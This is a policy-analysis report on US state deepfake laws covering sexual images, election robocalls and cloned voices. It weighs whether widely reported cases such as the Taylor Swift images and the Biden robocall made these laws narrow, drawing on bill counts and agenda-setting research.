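# How vivid cases shape the scope of AI laws: sexual deepfakes, election robocalls and cloned voices

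## Deepfake laws and the claim about their scope

Deepfake laws restrict realistic images, videos and recordings made with artificial intelligence, usually because they show real people saying or doing things they never did. In the United States, most of these are state laws. Legislatures began passing them in 2019 and passed the great majority from 2024 on, often soon after a widely reported case, such as fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, a robocall that cloned President Joe Biden's voice, or a song that imitated the rapper Drake's vocals. Critics suspect that such cases shape the wording of the laws as well as their timing, so that lawmakers address the publicized harm but not very similar ones.

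### Deepfakes, synthetic media and digital replicas

Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms*, traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit community whose members built face-swapping software in 2017 and used it to put women into pornographic scenes without their consent. The word's meaning has since widened. Ryan (2026), writing for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit online encyclopedia of American politics, defines a deepfake as any video, image or audio file made or altered with AI that realistically shows something that did not happen.

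Synthetic media is the wider class, covering anything a computer has generated or altered, whether or not it deceives anyone. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or appearance. The term comes from bills on performers' rights, especially the proposed federal NO FAKES Act, which would create the first federal right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The categories overlap, but an actor can license a digital replica of herself without deceiving anyone. New York now requires advertisers to label AI-generated "synthetic performers", according to the Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), and such a performer can be synthetic media without being a replica of anyone.

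Statutes do not follow these meanings. A 2023 Texas law defined a deepfake as a video, which excluded doctored photographs, while Minnesota's law from the same year also covers sound recordings and photographs. Williams concluded in 2024 that a woman whose Instagram picture was turned into an explicit image would probably have a legal remedy in California but not in Texas. Other states do not use the word "deepfake". In *Deepfakes in Elections*, Underhill and Kuckuk (2025) found election statutes that use "materially deceptive media", "doctored media" and "fabricated media". Some of these statutes do not mention AI.

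A law's scope, meaning the acts, people, media and times it covers, depends on its elements as well as its definitions. Elements are the conditions that must hold before a law applies, and intent is a common one. In the laws Williams compared, Washington and Iowa made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake in every instance, while Hawaii punished only a person who intended to substantially harm the victim. Someone who makes such images of a singer because he admires her has a defense in Hawaii but not in Iowa.

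### From sponsor to signature

The legislator who sponsors a bill decides much of its scope at the start. In *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, Balderree (2026), a Utah state senator, proposed banning the distribution of certain political deepfakes in the 45 days before a nominating convention, primary or general election. The ban would apply only if AI produced the fake, a reasonable person would take it for real, someone it depicts did not consent, and its purpose was to injure a candidate or influence the result. Each condition narrows the ban. It would not cover an equally convincing fake that an editor made by hand, or an AI fake released 46 days beforehand. Cases like these, which differ from a covered case in a single feature, are variants, and they help show where a law's scope ends.

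After a state bill is introduced in one chamber, a committee hears testimony, often including research from legislative staff, and can amend the bill or let it lapse. If the chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats these steps, except in Nebraska, which has only one. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, the consumer advocacy group's table of election-deepfake bills, lists Vermont's S.23 as introduced in January 2025, passed by the Senate in March and the House in June, and enacted in March 2026. In April 2025, between the two votes, Underhill and Kuckuk briefed Vermont lawmakers for the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does policy research for all the states. They covered other states' laws, the penalties and how a federal court had treated California's law. A committee can borrow wording from such testimony, so a state can adopt another state's narrow definition even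 if no local scandal suggested it.

Most of the bills in the Public Citizen table never became law, and they failed at different stages. Alaska's legislators passed SB 64 only after removing its deepfake provision. Illinois legislators merged four separate bills into one large elections bill in May 2026. Maryland's SB 361 passed the Senate and then the House in spring 2025 but still failed, and a successor became law a year later. The Massachusetts House passed two bills in February 2026, but the Senate had still not acted on them in August (Curi and Deehan, 2026, *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*). Governors in Virginia and Louisiana vetoed bills that both chambers had approved.

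A state law can still be blocked or overridden after it is signed. Courts have permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's election-deepfake laws on free-speech grounds. Federal law can also override state law (preemption). In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI models for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

### Penalties, lawsuits and labels

A state can make an act a crime, which means a prosecutor brings the case and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. It can also create a civil claim, which lets the victim sue, usually at her own expense, for money or a court order to stop. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, reports in *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* that Texas, New York and Minnesota made sexual deepfakes a crime, while California and Illinois at first gave victims only a civil claim.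 North Dakota does both. It treats distributing a sexual image to harm or humiliate the person in it as a misdemeanor and lets that person sue over the same act, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026).

Unlike a ban, a disclosure duty leaves a deepfake legal as long as it carries a label. Most election-deepfake laws take this form. NCSL counted 31 states with such laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning attached. Under Louisiana's disclosure law of June 2026, leaving the warning off an ad that deceives voters or damages a candidate's reputation can bring up to two years in prison. The law excludes candidates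 for federal office, so it does not require a label on a fake video of someone running for Congress. Maryland's ban carries up to five years, but the state must also show actual or intended harm to a voter or a ballot petition, and misleading people about a candidate does not automatically count as such harm. Maryland's law is stronger on paper, but it is much less clear whether it would cover more deepfakes in practice.

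Disclosure duties have begun to spread beyond elections. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law that will require advertisers to label realistic AI-generated performers from January 2027 (Agraz, 2026, *California Ads Must Disclose When Actors Are AI-Generated Under New Law*).

### How many laws there are

According to Ballotpedia's count of July 30, 2026, reported by Ryan, 49 states had passed at least one deepfake law since 2019. Forty-eight had a law on sexual deepfakes and 33 had one on political deepfakes, and 87% of all the laws dated from 2024 or later. Ohio is the state with none, since Ballotpedia (2026) named Ohio and New Mexico as the two without a sexual-deepfake law, and New Mexico has had an election-deepfake law since 2024. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 separate laws by July 2025, and states added 58 more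 in the first seven months of 2026, so the total must now be above 230. Of the 64 laws that states passed in the first half of 2025, 42 were about sexual content and 8 were about political communications.

Of the 48 states with such laws, only 36 cover both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. The other twelve cover just one. 404 Media, a technology news site, gave Wisconsin as an example of a state whose law at the time protected only minors.

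Other counts are lower, mainly because their criteria are narrower. MultiState says that "over half" of states have made explicit deepfakes a crime, which leaves out states that allow only lawsuits. In January 2026 it counted 28 states that ban creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Davis (2026) in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*. For election laws, Ballotpedia's count of 33 states and NCSL's count of 31 are mostly compatible. The enacted bills in Public Citizen's table also come to 33 states, including Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. By August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported only 29 laws in effect, with California's and Hawaii's blocked.

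Counts of bills diverge even more. CAID, the University of Denver group behind another tracker, counts 125 deepfake bills introduced in the states in 2025. Ballotpedia's figures for the first half of that year, which include bills carried over from 2024, add up to 335. Ballotpedia's tracking also starts in 2019, although some states have had laws on computer-generated child sexual abuse images since the 1990s. A state whose old statute already covered such images therefore appears to have no law until it passes a new one.

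Two academic reviews sort deepfake legislation by subject. In *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025) analyzed 319 state bills proposed from 2019 to 2024. They found a surge in 2024 and a fragmented approach, with most bills covering political or sexually explicit content. In *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, Fichtner and Strader (2026) examined states' use of criminal law and found 89 laws enacted in 41 states between January 2018 and May 2025. They sorted the prohibited acts into four categories: child sexual abuse material, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes, and a mixed group of emerging uses such as commercial impersonation and fraud.

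This clustering around sex and elections could have arisen because headlines drove legislation, or because older fraud statutes already dealt with most fake-voice scams and legislators saw no need for new ones. Counting laws by subject is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Five premises

The Brennan Center's *States Take the Lead in Regulating AI in Elections* (2024) made an early version of the complaint that legislators were very focused on deepfakes of themselves and less so on AI's other possible harms to democracy. In legal terms, the complaint is that the laws are underinclusive, covering less than their stated purpose calls for. Critics have also faulted deepfake bills for being overinclusive, or covering too much. Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) found that legal and deepfake experts thought the first bills too broad, too vague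 or too weak. One law can have both faults. California's AB 2839 applied only to election material, and only around election time, but the federal judge who blocked it called most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" because it also restricted satire.

The claim about vivid cases (reported harms that are easy to picture and have an identifiable victim) has five parts, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

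1. Vivid cases put a problem on the agenda, the set of problems that lawmakers are paying serious attention to. Bills already moving before the case would tell against this, as would an equal rise in bills on subjects the case did not touch. California and Texas passed election-deepfake laws in 2019, more than four years before the Biden robocall, so the robocall cannot explain those.
2. The resulting law copies features of the case, such as its medium, its type of victim or its timing. The evidence against would be a statute that reaches well past the case, or wording that is older than it. Minnesota put sexual and election deepfakes into a single bill in May 2023, before the Swift images or the robocall.
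3. Structurally similar harms fall outside the law. These are harms that the same kind of act causes in the same way, and that the same remedy could reach. The premise fails wherever a variant turns out to be covered after all, by the new law or by an older one on fraud, harassment or the right of publicity (a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice).
4. Vividness, rather than something else, is the cause of the narrow scope. Equally narrow laws on subjects with no famous case would count against it. So would a drafting record in which a broad bill shrank after free-speech objections.
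5. The gaps last. Later amendments that close them within a few sessions would count against this. MultiState expected the sexual-deepfake bills of 2026 to reach beyond the individuals who create the images.

The claim depends most on its premise that vivid cases caused the laws to be narrow. Without that premise, it is only the observation that new laws tend to be narrow, which is also true of many laws that no scandal prompted. The premise is also the hardest to test because several possible causes coincided. The Swift images and the robocall both appeared in 2024, which was also a presidential election year, and image and voice generators had just become cheap and good enough for anyone to use.

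Timing is also a problem for the last premise. Legislators have had at most two later annual sessions in which to amend a law passed in 2024, and some legislatures, such as Texas's, hold regular sessions only every other year. 87% of deepfake laws are that recent, so any gaps still open in them may just be ones that legislators haven't got round to closing. The remaining laws have been around long enough for an open gap to be stronger evidence, but most of them were passed before the famous cases of 2024.

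## How a striking event gets lawmakers' attention

The premise that vivid cases put a problem on the agenda is probably the easiest of the five to test, because political scientists have studied for decades how problems reach lawmakers and every bill has a date of introduction. Most of the 2024 wave of state deepfake bills began before the Biden robocall and the fake images of Taylor Swift appeared in late January of that year. If those two cases had put deepfakes on state agendas, the wave should have begun then.

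### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account of agenda-setting comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book has over 30,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. The problem stream consists of the issues competing for lawmakers' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists, lobbyists and legislative staff develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The politics stream covers the party balance, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period when someone can attach a ready proposal to a pressing problem while the politics are favorable. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, because they invest time and money in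 a proposal and wait for the chance to push it.

Suppose a state senator drafted a bill on election deepfakes in 2023, but her colleagues thought it premature. If a recording in a clone of the president's voice then tells people not to vote, she can present the old bill as a response. On Kingdon's account, the event affects when the bill moves forward, but its wording may predate the event.

Kingdon thought that statistics and program evaluations often fail to get a problem noticed without "a little push". The push could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, another political scientist, argued in a 2018 workshop paper that this category was too broad.

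Birkland had offered a tighter definition in 1997, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, call the gold standard in research on disaster policy. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland included "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will focus attention.

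The robocall fits this definition well. It was sudden, it targeted voters in one state, and officials learned of it at about the same time as the public. The Swift images fit less clearly, since sexual deepfakes were neither rare nor new by 2024. The attention was sudden, though, with millions of people seeing or reading about one victim within a few days. When a victim is unknown, legislators and the public do not learn of her case at the same time, so it is not a focusing event on Birkland's definition, however badly she is harmed.

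Slow problems can still get onto the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues measured how often Congress and the *New York Times* mentioned infectious diseases from 1995 to 2020, and concluded that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both agendas even though it did not meet the classic definition of a focusing event. They also found no sharp line between an event and a build-up of cases, because cases that accumulate quickly enough can reach the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. Sexual deepfakes in 2023 may have been such a problem.

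According to the same review, a single striking event usually does not create an opportunity for policy change. Most disasters bring a rise in negative coverage, but many do not change the agenda. Opportunities tend to arise as experience accumulates, sometimes including the experience of neighboring jurisdictions. Sudden and severe events have a better chance of creating one. It would be unusual for one robocall to have set off hundreds of bills.

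### Long quiet and sudden bursts

In work published in 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the idea of "policy monopolies" to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these monopolies as stable conditions that control both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. An issue stays with specialists while they treat it as a technical matter. If others succeed in describing it as a question of, say, children's safety, new committees take an interest and the monopoly can break down, which brings a burst of attention.

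Deepfakes fit this pattern only partly, because there was not much of a monopoly to break. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied AI policy in state legislatures from 2019 to 2022 and found that the issue had no settled definition, stable coalitions or obvious institutional home. States still introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills in those years, so a new subject can grow quickly without a monopoly breaking down. Researchers in this tradition also count court rulings and other political developments as shocks, so a burst of bills alone does not show that a scandal caused it.

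Anthony Downs proposed a different pattern in 1972, the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts worry about a bad condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and brings a burst of enthusiasm for solving the problem. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and the issue ends up getting only occasional attention. Downs thought conditions are often worse before the public notices them than afterwards.

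On Downs's view, sponsors have to pass a law before the enthusiasm runs out. But states were still passing dozens of deepfake laws in 2026, more than two years after the robocall. New cases may have renewed attention, or attention may never have depended much on the cases of January 2024. Birkland, unlike Downs, held that an event can cause lasting change. DeLeo and colleagues' review gives the example of the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

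### Why one case can outweigh many

The theories so far concern institutions, but the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein started from psychology. Their paper *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) builds on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, this habit helps a belief about a danger spread from person to person. A striking event usually sets off the cascade. Some people then adopt the belief because others seem to hold it and they have little information of their own (an informational cascade). Others go along in public because they want approval or fear criticism (a reputational cascade). Each endorsement makes the danger easier to bring to mind, and so more believable to the next person.

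The same thing could happen in a legislature. Few legislators in early 2024 knew how common voice cloning was, so a colleague's alarm was useful information. Voting against a bill on sexual deepfakes also looks bad, even if the legislator objects only to the drafting. Kuran and Sunstein added that activists, companies and officials can start cascades deliberately. They called those who do this "availability entrepreneurs" and gave the example of corporations that publicize enormous punitive damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits.

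They thought cascades could get a neglected problem discussed, but they were mainly worried that governments would spend heavily on small risks. A cascade might also lead a legislature to pass a law that is far too broad, which is the fault critics find in deepfake laws. The experts who criticized the first deepfake bills in 2019 thought some of them were too broad.

A related idea is the identifiable-victim effect, which is people's tendency to respond more strongly to one particular person in trouble than to a large number of anonymous people in the same trouble. In the best-known experiment, from *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid participants $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics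 about hunger affecting millions of people in Africa gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the story's effect.

In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the well-known experiment with about a thousand people and found no support for the effect. Even if it exists among donors, it may not carry over to legislators, who have staff, constituents and many other demands on their time. If it does hold in a committee room, a sponsor who wants votes has a reason to talk about one famous victim and leave out the figures on everyone else. The committee might then have little reason to ask whether the bill would help a victim whose case differed in some detail.

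### Attention and scope

A legislature can give a problem much attention and then pass a broad law, a narrow law or nothing. The Exxon Valdez spill involved one tanker in Alaska, but the act that followed substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills. School shootings repeatedly draw lawmakers' attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom lead to policy change, partly because rival groups promote so many competing versions of the problem. All of these events were vivid, so vividness cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

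Kingdon's streams framework does not predict how broad a law will be either. He designed it to explain which problems get onto the agenda, and *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* considers whether it can be extended to explain the scale and scope of the resulting change. If a window opens, the breadth of the law depends on which proposal was ready, and the theory allows for any kind of proposal. Baumgartner and Jones predict a large change when a policy monopoly collapses, but that change could be one sweeping statute or a hundred small ones. Downs's cycle predicts how long sponsors have, but a sponsor in a hurry might cut a bill down to get it passed, or might pass a loosely worded one because nobody had time to narrow it.

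Framing is the closest link between attention and scope. DeLeo and colleagues report that the way people frame an event defines the underlying problem, and so narrows the range of possible solutions. A legislator could treat the robocall as an attempt to keep people from voting, and propose a ban on lying to voters about elections, whatever the method. She could treat it as an impersonation of a candidate, and propose requiring labels on AI-generated political ads. Or she could treat it as an unauthorized copy of a voice, and propose a law that would also protect singers and private citizens. All three bills would respond to the same event but cover very different sets of cases.

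Because AI cuts across many subjects, advocates can attach a bill to whichever established policy area has the friendliest politics, a practice Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A deepfake bill will probably cover candidates and campaigns if it goes through election law, and intimate images if it goes through the criminal code's provisions on them. A striking case may influence which policy area advocates choose, but the sponsor's committee seat will too.

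### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories about AI get legislators' attention in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them, and randomly assigned each office one of six versions. Some versions told a story about AI, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version gave only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics. All invited the office to a webinar for legislators in December 2021. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on the linked material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

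Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in 100 of the offices sent stories would have. The researchers considered the difference between stories and expert information too small to matter and concluded that the two were equally effective. Ethical and economic framings also did equally well.

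This result only partly supports the idea that vivid cases get lawmakers' attention. A story got more attention than a bland introduction, but a fact sheet increased attention by almost as much. If vividness mattered especially to legislators, the stories should have done clearly better than the fact sheets. However, the experiment was not a clean test of vividness. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories used, one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and the other about growing competition between the United States and China. Only the story about Williams has an identifiable victim, and the reported average for stories combines both kinds.

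Opening a link is also a much smaller step than putting deepfakes on the agenda, and the email arrived without the television coverage that made the Swift images hard to ignore. The study's findings about the recipients are probably more useful. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy were more likely to engage, whichever kind of message they got, and so were those in better-resourced legislatures. Legislators new to a subject may be more receptive to the first information they get about it, and in early 2024 many were new to deepfakes.

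Another field experiment suggests that stories matter less. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* reports on emails that researchers sent to party candidates about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or public schools. Each email highlighted one of four things: statistics on the problem, public opinion about it, rival parties' attention to it, or news coverage of it. PoliSciData's summary gives click rates of 26.9% for statistics and 26.5% for public opinion, with lower rates for rival parties and news coverage. Most vivid cases reach legislators through news coverage, so this is some evidence against the idea that striking events get their attention. But being told that the media are covering school problems is much less vivid than watching coverage of a particular child.

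At the federal level, vivid harms seem to have mattered little in the early years of AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found minimal attention to events or statistics about AI's social and ethical harms, compared with economic and geopolitical ones. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams could have changed that, but apparently it did not.

### Most of the bills came first

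Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* reports a count by BSA, a software industry trade group, made as the 2024 state legislative sessions began. As of February 7, 2024, more than 40 states had a total of 407 AI-related bills, up from 67 a year earlier. Nearly half were about deepfakes, and legislators in 33 states had proposed AI bills on elections. These bills may look like a response to the robocall and the Swift images, which had been in the news for two weeks.

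The robocall and the Swift images cannot explain all 407 AI bills pending on February 7, because many were introduced before either event. The robocall went out on January 21, and the images spread around January 24 and 25. Legislators introduced 211 of the bills in January, about 50 a week. If that pace was steady, about 120 bills came between the robocall and February 7, and around 290 came earlier. Even if all of January's bills came in the last ten days of the month, close to 150 were pending before January, more than twice the total a year earlier. Some of the bills introduced just after the robocall must also have been in drafting before it.

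Bills on other subjects increased too. Slightly more than half of the 407 bills, or over 200, had nothing to do with deepfakes and covered matters such as discrimination and facial recognition. The year before, there had been 67 bills on all AI subjects combined, so bills on subjects that neither case touched at least tripled. Part of the increase may be due to some legislatures carrying bills over from the first year of a two-year session to the second, which would raise the count in even-numbered years. However, several states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which lowers the count.

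Legislators may still have had earlier vivid cases in mind when they drafted bills for 2024. The fake Drake song appeared in April 2023, and that autumn the national press covered high school girls in New Jersey whose classmates had made fake nude images of them. States may also have influenced each other. Matt Lenz, a BSA director, told Axios that "a lot of the deepfake language is similar across states" and that BSA was seeing "a lot of coordination". If sponsors were sharing text, a bill in one state could be a response to a case in another, or to no case at all.

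The best-known yearly series points to an even earlier start. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, CAID counts one deepfake bill in 2022, 59 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 125 in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures weaken the premise, because the jump came a year before the robocall and the Swift images, and the number of bills fell in 2024, when both appeared.

But CAID's 2024 figure is hard to believe. Nearly half of the 407 bills BSA had counted by the first week of February is close to 200, about five times CAID's count for the whole year. Leaving out some states accounts for part of the gap. The yearly figures from 2022 to 2025 add up to 227, while CAID's total since 2019 is more than 400. CAID also finds bills by keyword search, and a bill must match both a concept such as "synthetic media" and a core AI term, so the search could easily miss a bill that bans "fabricated"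 images without mentioning AI.

The tracker also contains no deepfake bills for Indiana, Maine or Michigan, although all three have sexual-deepfake laws by Ballotpedia's count. These gaps make it too incomplete to show that interest fell between 2023 and 2024. The dip also conflicts with the surge that Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found in 2024. The rise from one bill to 59 is more believable, because BSA's figures also show rapid growth during 2023, from 67 AI bills in February to 191 by September.

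CAID attributes the 2023 jump to the release of cheap generative tools, naming ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion and voice-cloning services. The timing fits, since Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, came out in August 2022 and ChatGPT that November, just before the 2023 sessions. The tools would also explain why bills on discrimination and other AI subjects increased along with those on deepfakes, which the robocall and the Swift images cannot. ChatGPT is an odd inclusion because it produced only text at its release. It could have made legislators more interested in AI generally, but it did not let people clone voices or make fake nudes.

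The tools and the cases are related causes, because cheap tools made the cases easy to produce. A legislator who worried about voice cloning in 2023 may have been thinking of the software, a news story about its misuse, or both. Counts of introduced bills cannot separate these concerns, but they can show that deepfakes were on many state agendas before anyone had heard the robocall.

Introducing a bill is also a poor measure of serious attention, because it takes a legislator very little effort. Kingdon distinguished the subjects officials are discussing from the shorter list they are about to decide on. Of the 191 AI bills that BSA counted by September 2023, only 14 became law. A striking case in January 2024 could have helped the others get hearings and votes, even if it played no part in why their sponsors wrote them. A bill that advanced this way would keep its 2023 wording unless a committee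 rewrote it to match the news.

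## How to tell whether a law's scope follows the event behind it

If a committee rewrites a bill to match the news, the change shows up in the bill's wording. But a law can resemble an event by coincidence, and it can leave out a harm for reasons unrelated to any event. The safest way to test whether a law copies the event that triggered it, and whether it excludes similar harms, is to compare the case with the statute one element at a time.

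### Eight elements

Eight elements can limit the scope of a deepfake law. The first is the medium, such as video, sound, a still image or text. The person depicted may have to be a candidate, a minor or a performer, or may be anyone. The content may have to be sexual or concern an election. The act can be making a fake, sharing it, hosting it on a website or supplying the software, and different people usually do each of these. The remaining elements are intent, the time window, the remedy, and any exceptions, such as for satire or news reporting.

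One narrow element can make a law narrow even if all its other elements are broad. For example, a law that covers every medium, victim and kind of act, but only in the 30 days before a vote, doesn't apply to a fake that circulates months earlier.

Calling a whole law narrow therefore isn't very informative. A law is narrow on one element if changing only that element of a covered case puts a structurally similar harm outside the law. It follows the event on that element if its limit also matches the event, as when a scandal about a fake video leads to a law that covers only video. Premise 2 is about following the event, and premise 3 is about narrowness.

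Some gaps in a law's coverage are unavoidable, because any rule with a number in it treats some nearly identical cases differently. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) gives the example of a securities rule that restricts someone who owns 10.01% of a company's stock but not someone who owns 9.99%. Likewise, a fake released 31 days before an election is weak evidence against a law that covers only the last 30 days. Stronger evidence would be that most of the fakes that did damage came out before those 30 days.

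### When are two harms similar?

Two cases are structurally similar if they involve the same kind of act, cause harm in the same way, and could be addressed by the same remedy. A phone call in a cloned presidential voice that tells people not to vote is structurally similar to a fake video of the president with the same message. In both, someone fabricates a recording of a real person, voters believe it and stay home, and the state could prosecute whoever made it. A scam call in a cloned grandchild's voice uses the same technology, but it harms listeners by taking their money, and a labeling rule for political ads would not help against it. Leaving the scam call out of an election law is therefore not a sign that the law's scope follows the event behind it.

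This test depends on how broadly the "same" act is described. Almost nothing else counts if the act is cloning a president's voice, while most fraud counts if it is deceiving people. Taking the description from the law's stated purpose partly solves this. A legislature that says it wants to stop fabricated recordings from misleading voters has chosen how broadly to describe the problem, and it is fair to judge the law by that description. But the law's sponsors also write the statement of purpose, often with the event fresh in mind, so it may be too narrow as well.

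Many harms can also happen in more than one way. A fake nude image can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, while a fake video of a bribe does harm mainly when people believe it. Many cases fall in between, and a critic can make them look similar or different by choosing whether to stress the humiliation or the deception.

The remedy condition has a different problem, because the available remedies depend partly on the courts. If judges would strike down a ban on some political fakes for violating free speech, that remedy is unavailable, so the gap does not count against the legislature. This allowance makes the test lenient, but without it every gap left because of a constitutional limit would look like an oversight by the sponsor.

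### A gap in a statute and a gap in the law

Showing that a harm is uncovered requires searching the state's other laws, because older laws may cover a variant that a deepfake statute misses.

Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, did a version of this search for election deepfakes. Goldberg transcribed what legislators said in committee hearings and compared the dangers they wanted new laws to address with the dangers behind older laws. The legislators talked about election security, candidates' reputations and voters' access to true information. The older laws covered dangers such as voter intimidation, conspiracies against people's rights, robocalls and fraudulent fundraising. The two sets of dangers overlapped only partly, mostly where candidates misrepresent themselves, and Goldberg concluded that the new laws were necessary.

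This is good evidence that the older laws had different aims, but weaker evidence about what they cover. Prosecutors need a statute's words to fit the case, whatever its sponsors had in mind. *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (Rachlinski, 2006) gives the example of RICO, the federal racketeering statute. Congress wrote it to fight the mafia, but prosecutors and private parties have since used it in many ways that Congress did not foresee. An old impersonation law might be as flexible.

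On the other hand, a law can cover a harm and still be of little use to the victim. *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* (Rhone, 2026) describes the case of Sabrina Javellana, a Florida city commissioner who spent months trying to fight manipulated images of herself online. In 2022 she testified for one of the country's first bills on pornographic deepfakes, which passed. She considered suing, found the likely cost overwhelming, and ended her political career. Changing the law's definition of a deepfake would not have lowered that cost.

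### How an event gets into the wording

Testimony such as Javellana's can bring the details of a case into a law if a committee hears what happened to a victim and amends the bill so that it would have helped her. Florida's bill already existed when Javellana spoke, so her story could have changed the text only through an amendment. A difference between the versions before and after the hearing would be evidence that it did.

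The influence of a sponsor's favorite anecdote is harder to trace because the anecdote may have shaped the first draft. Hearing records can show which case the sponsor had in mind, but not what the bill would have looked like without it. When states copy each other's bills, the earliest version in any state is the one to compare with the news.

Even a close match between an event and a law's text has to be compared with what similar laws usually cover. If most deepfake laws cover audio, a law that covers audio after an audio scandal is little evidence that the scandal shaped its scope. An unusual feature is much better evidence, especially if it first appears in the text after the event and is missing from laws that other states passed on the same subject without such a case.

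### Does the case at hand distort the rule?

Schauer's argument is the best reason to expect this kind of copying, although it was originally about judges. In common-law systems, judges make rules while deciding individual disputes. Schauer thought this might make the rules worse, whereas lawyers have traditionally considered it an advantage because a real dispute shows how a rule would work in practice.

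A rule governs future cases, so whoever writes it has to guess what those cases will be like. When a judge writes one, the dispute at hand comes to mind most easily, and by the availability heuristic the judge takes it to be more typical than it is. The dispute also serves as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little even when warned about the effect. It frames the problem by drawing attention to whichever features it happens to have. Finally, the judge must decide the dispute, and is tempted to announce whatever rule gives the right result for the parties.

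Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained small errors. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a libel suit only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer thinks the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for a rule on public figures. He admits that his examples might be unrepresentative, and offers them to show that the distortion can happen, without estimating how often.

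Schauer suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a vivid example distorts legislators' rules less than a judge's because legislators don't have to decide anyone's case. He conceded that legislators are still vulnerable, and mentioned hearings with sympathetic victims and Megan's Law, the sex-offender notification law that followed the murder of seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Schauer and Zeckhauser were more pessimistic in *The Trouble with Cases*. They thought it extremely unlikely that a legislature moved by one person's story would pass a law that failed to "solve" that person's problem.

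Schauer and Zeckhauser expected the laws to be too broad, and none of this predicts that they will be too narrow. They compared a prominent case to an object that casts a shadow, and argued that lawmakers also apply its lesson to cases in the penumbra, the half-lit area around the shadow, where it doesn't fit.

Rachlinski's idea of "excess tailoring" is closer to the complaint about deepfake laws. It describes a legislature that fits its solution so closely to the details of one problem that it misses the underlying one. He compares this to a statistical model that fits its original data too well and so predicts new data badly. But his example is also a broad law, which Congress passed to cover abandoned waste sites nationwide after chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls. He argues that the law's demanding cleanup standards suited a residential neighborhood but wasted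 money on rural or undeveloped land. Love Canal thus shaped the remedy, but the law still covered a wide range of sites. This supports premise 2 but does little to support premise 3.

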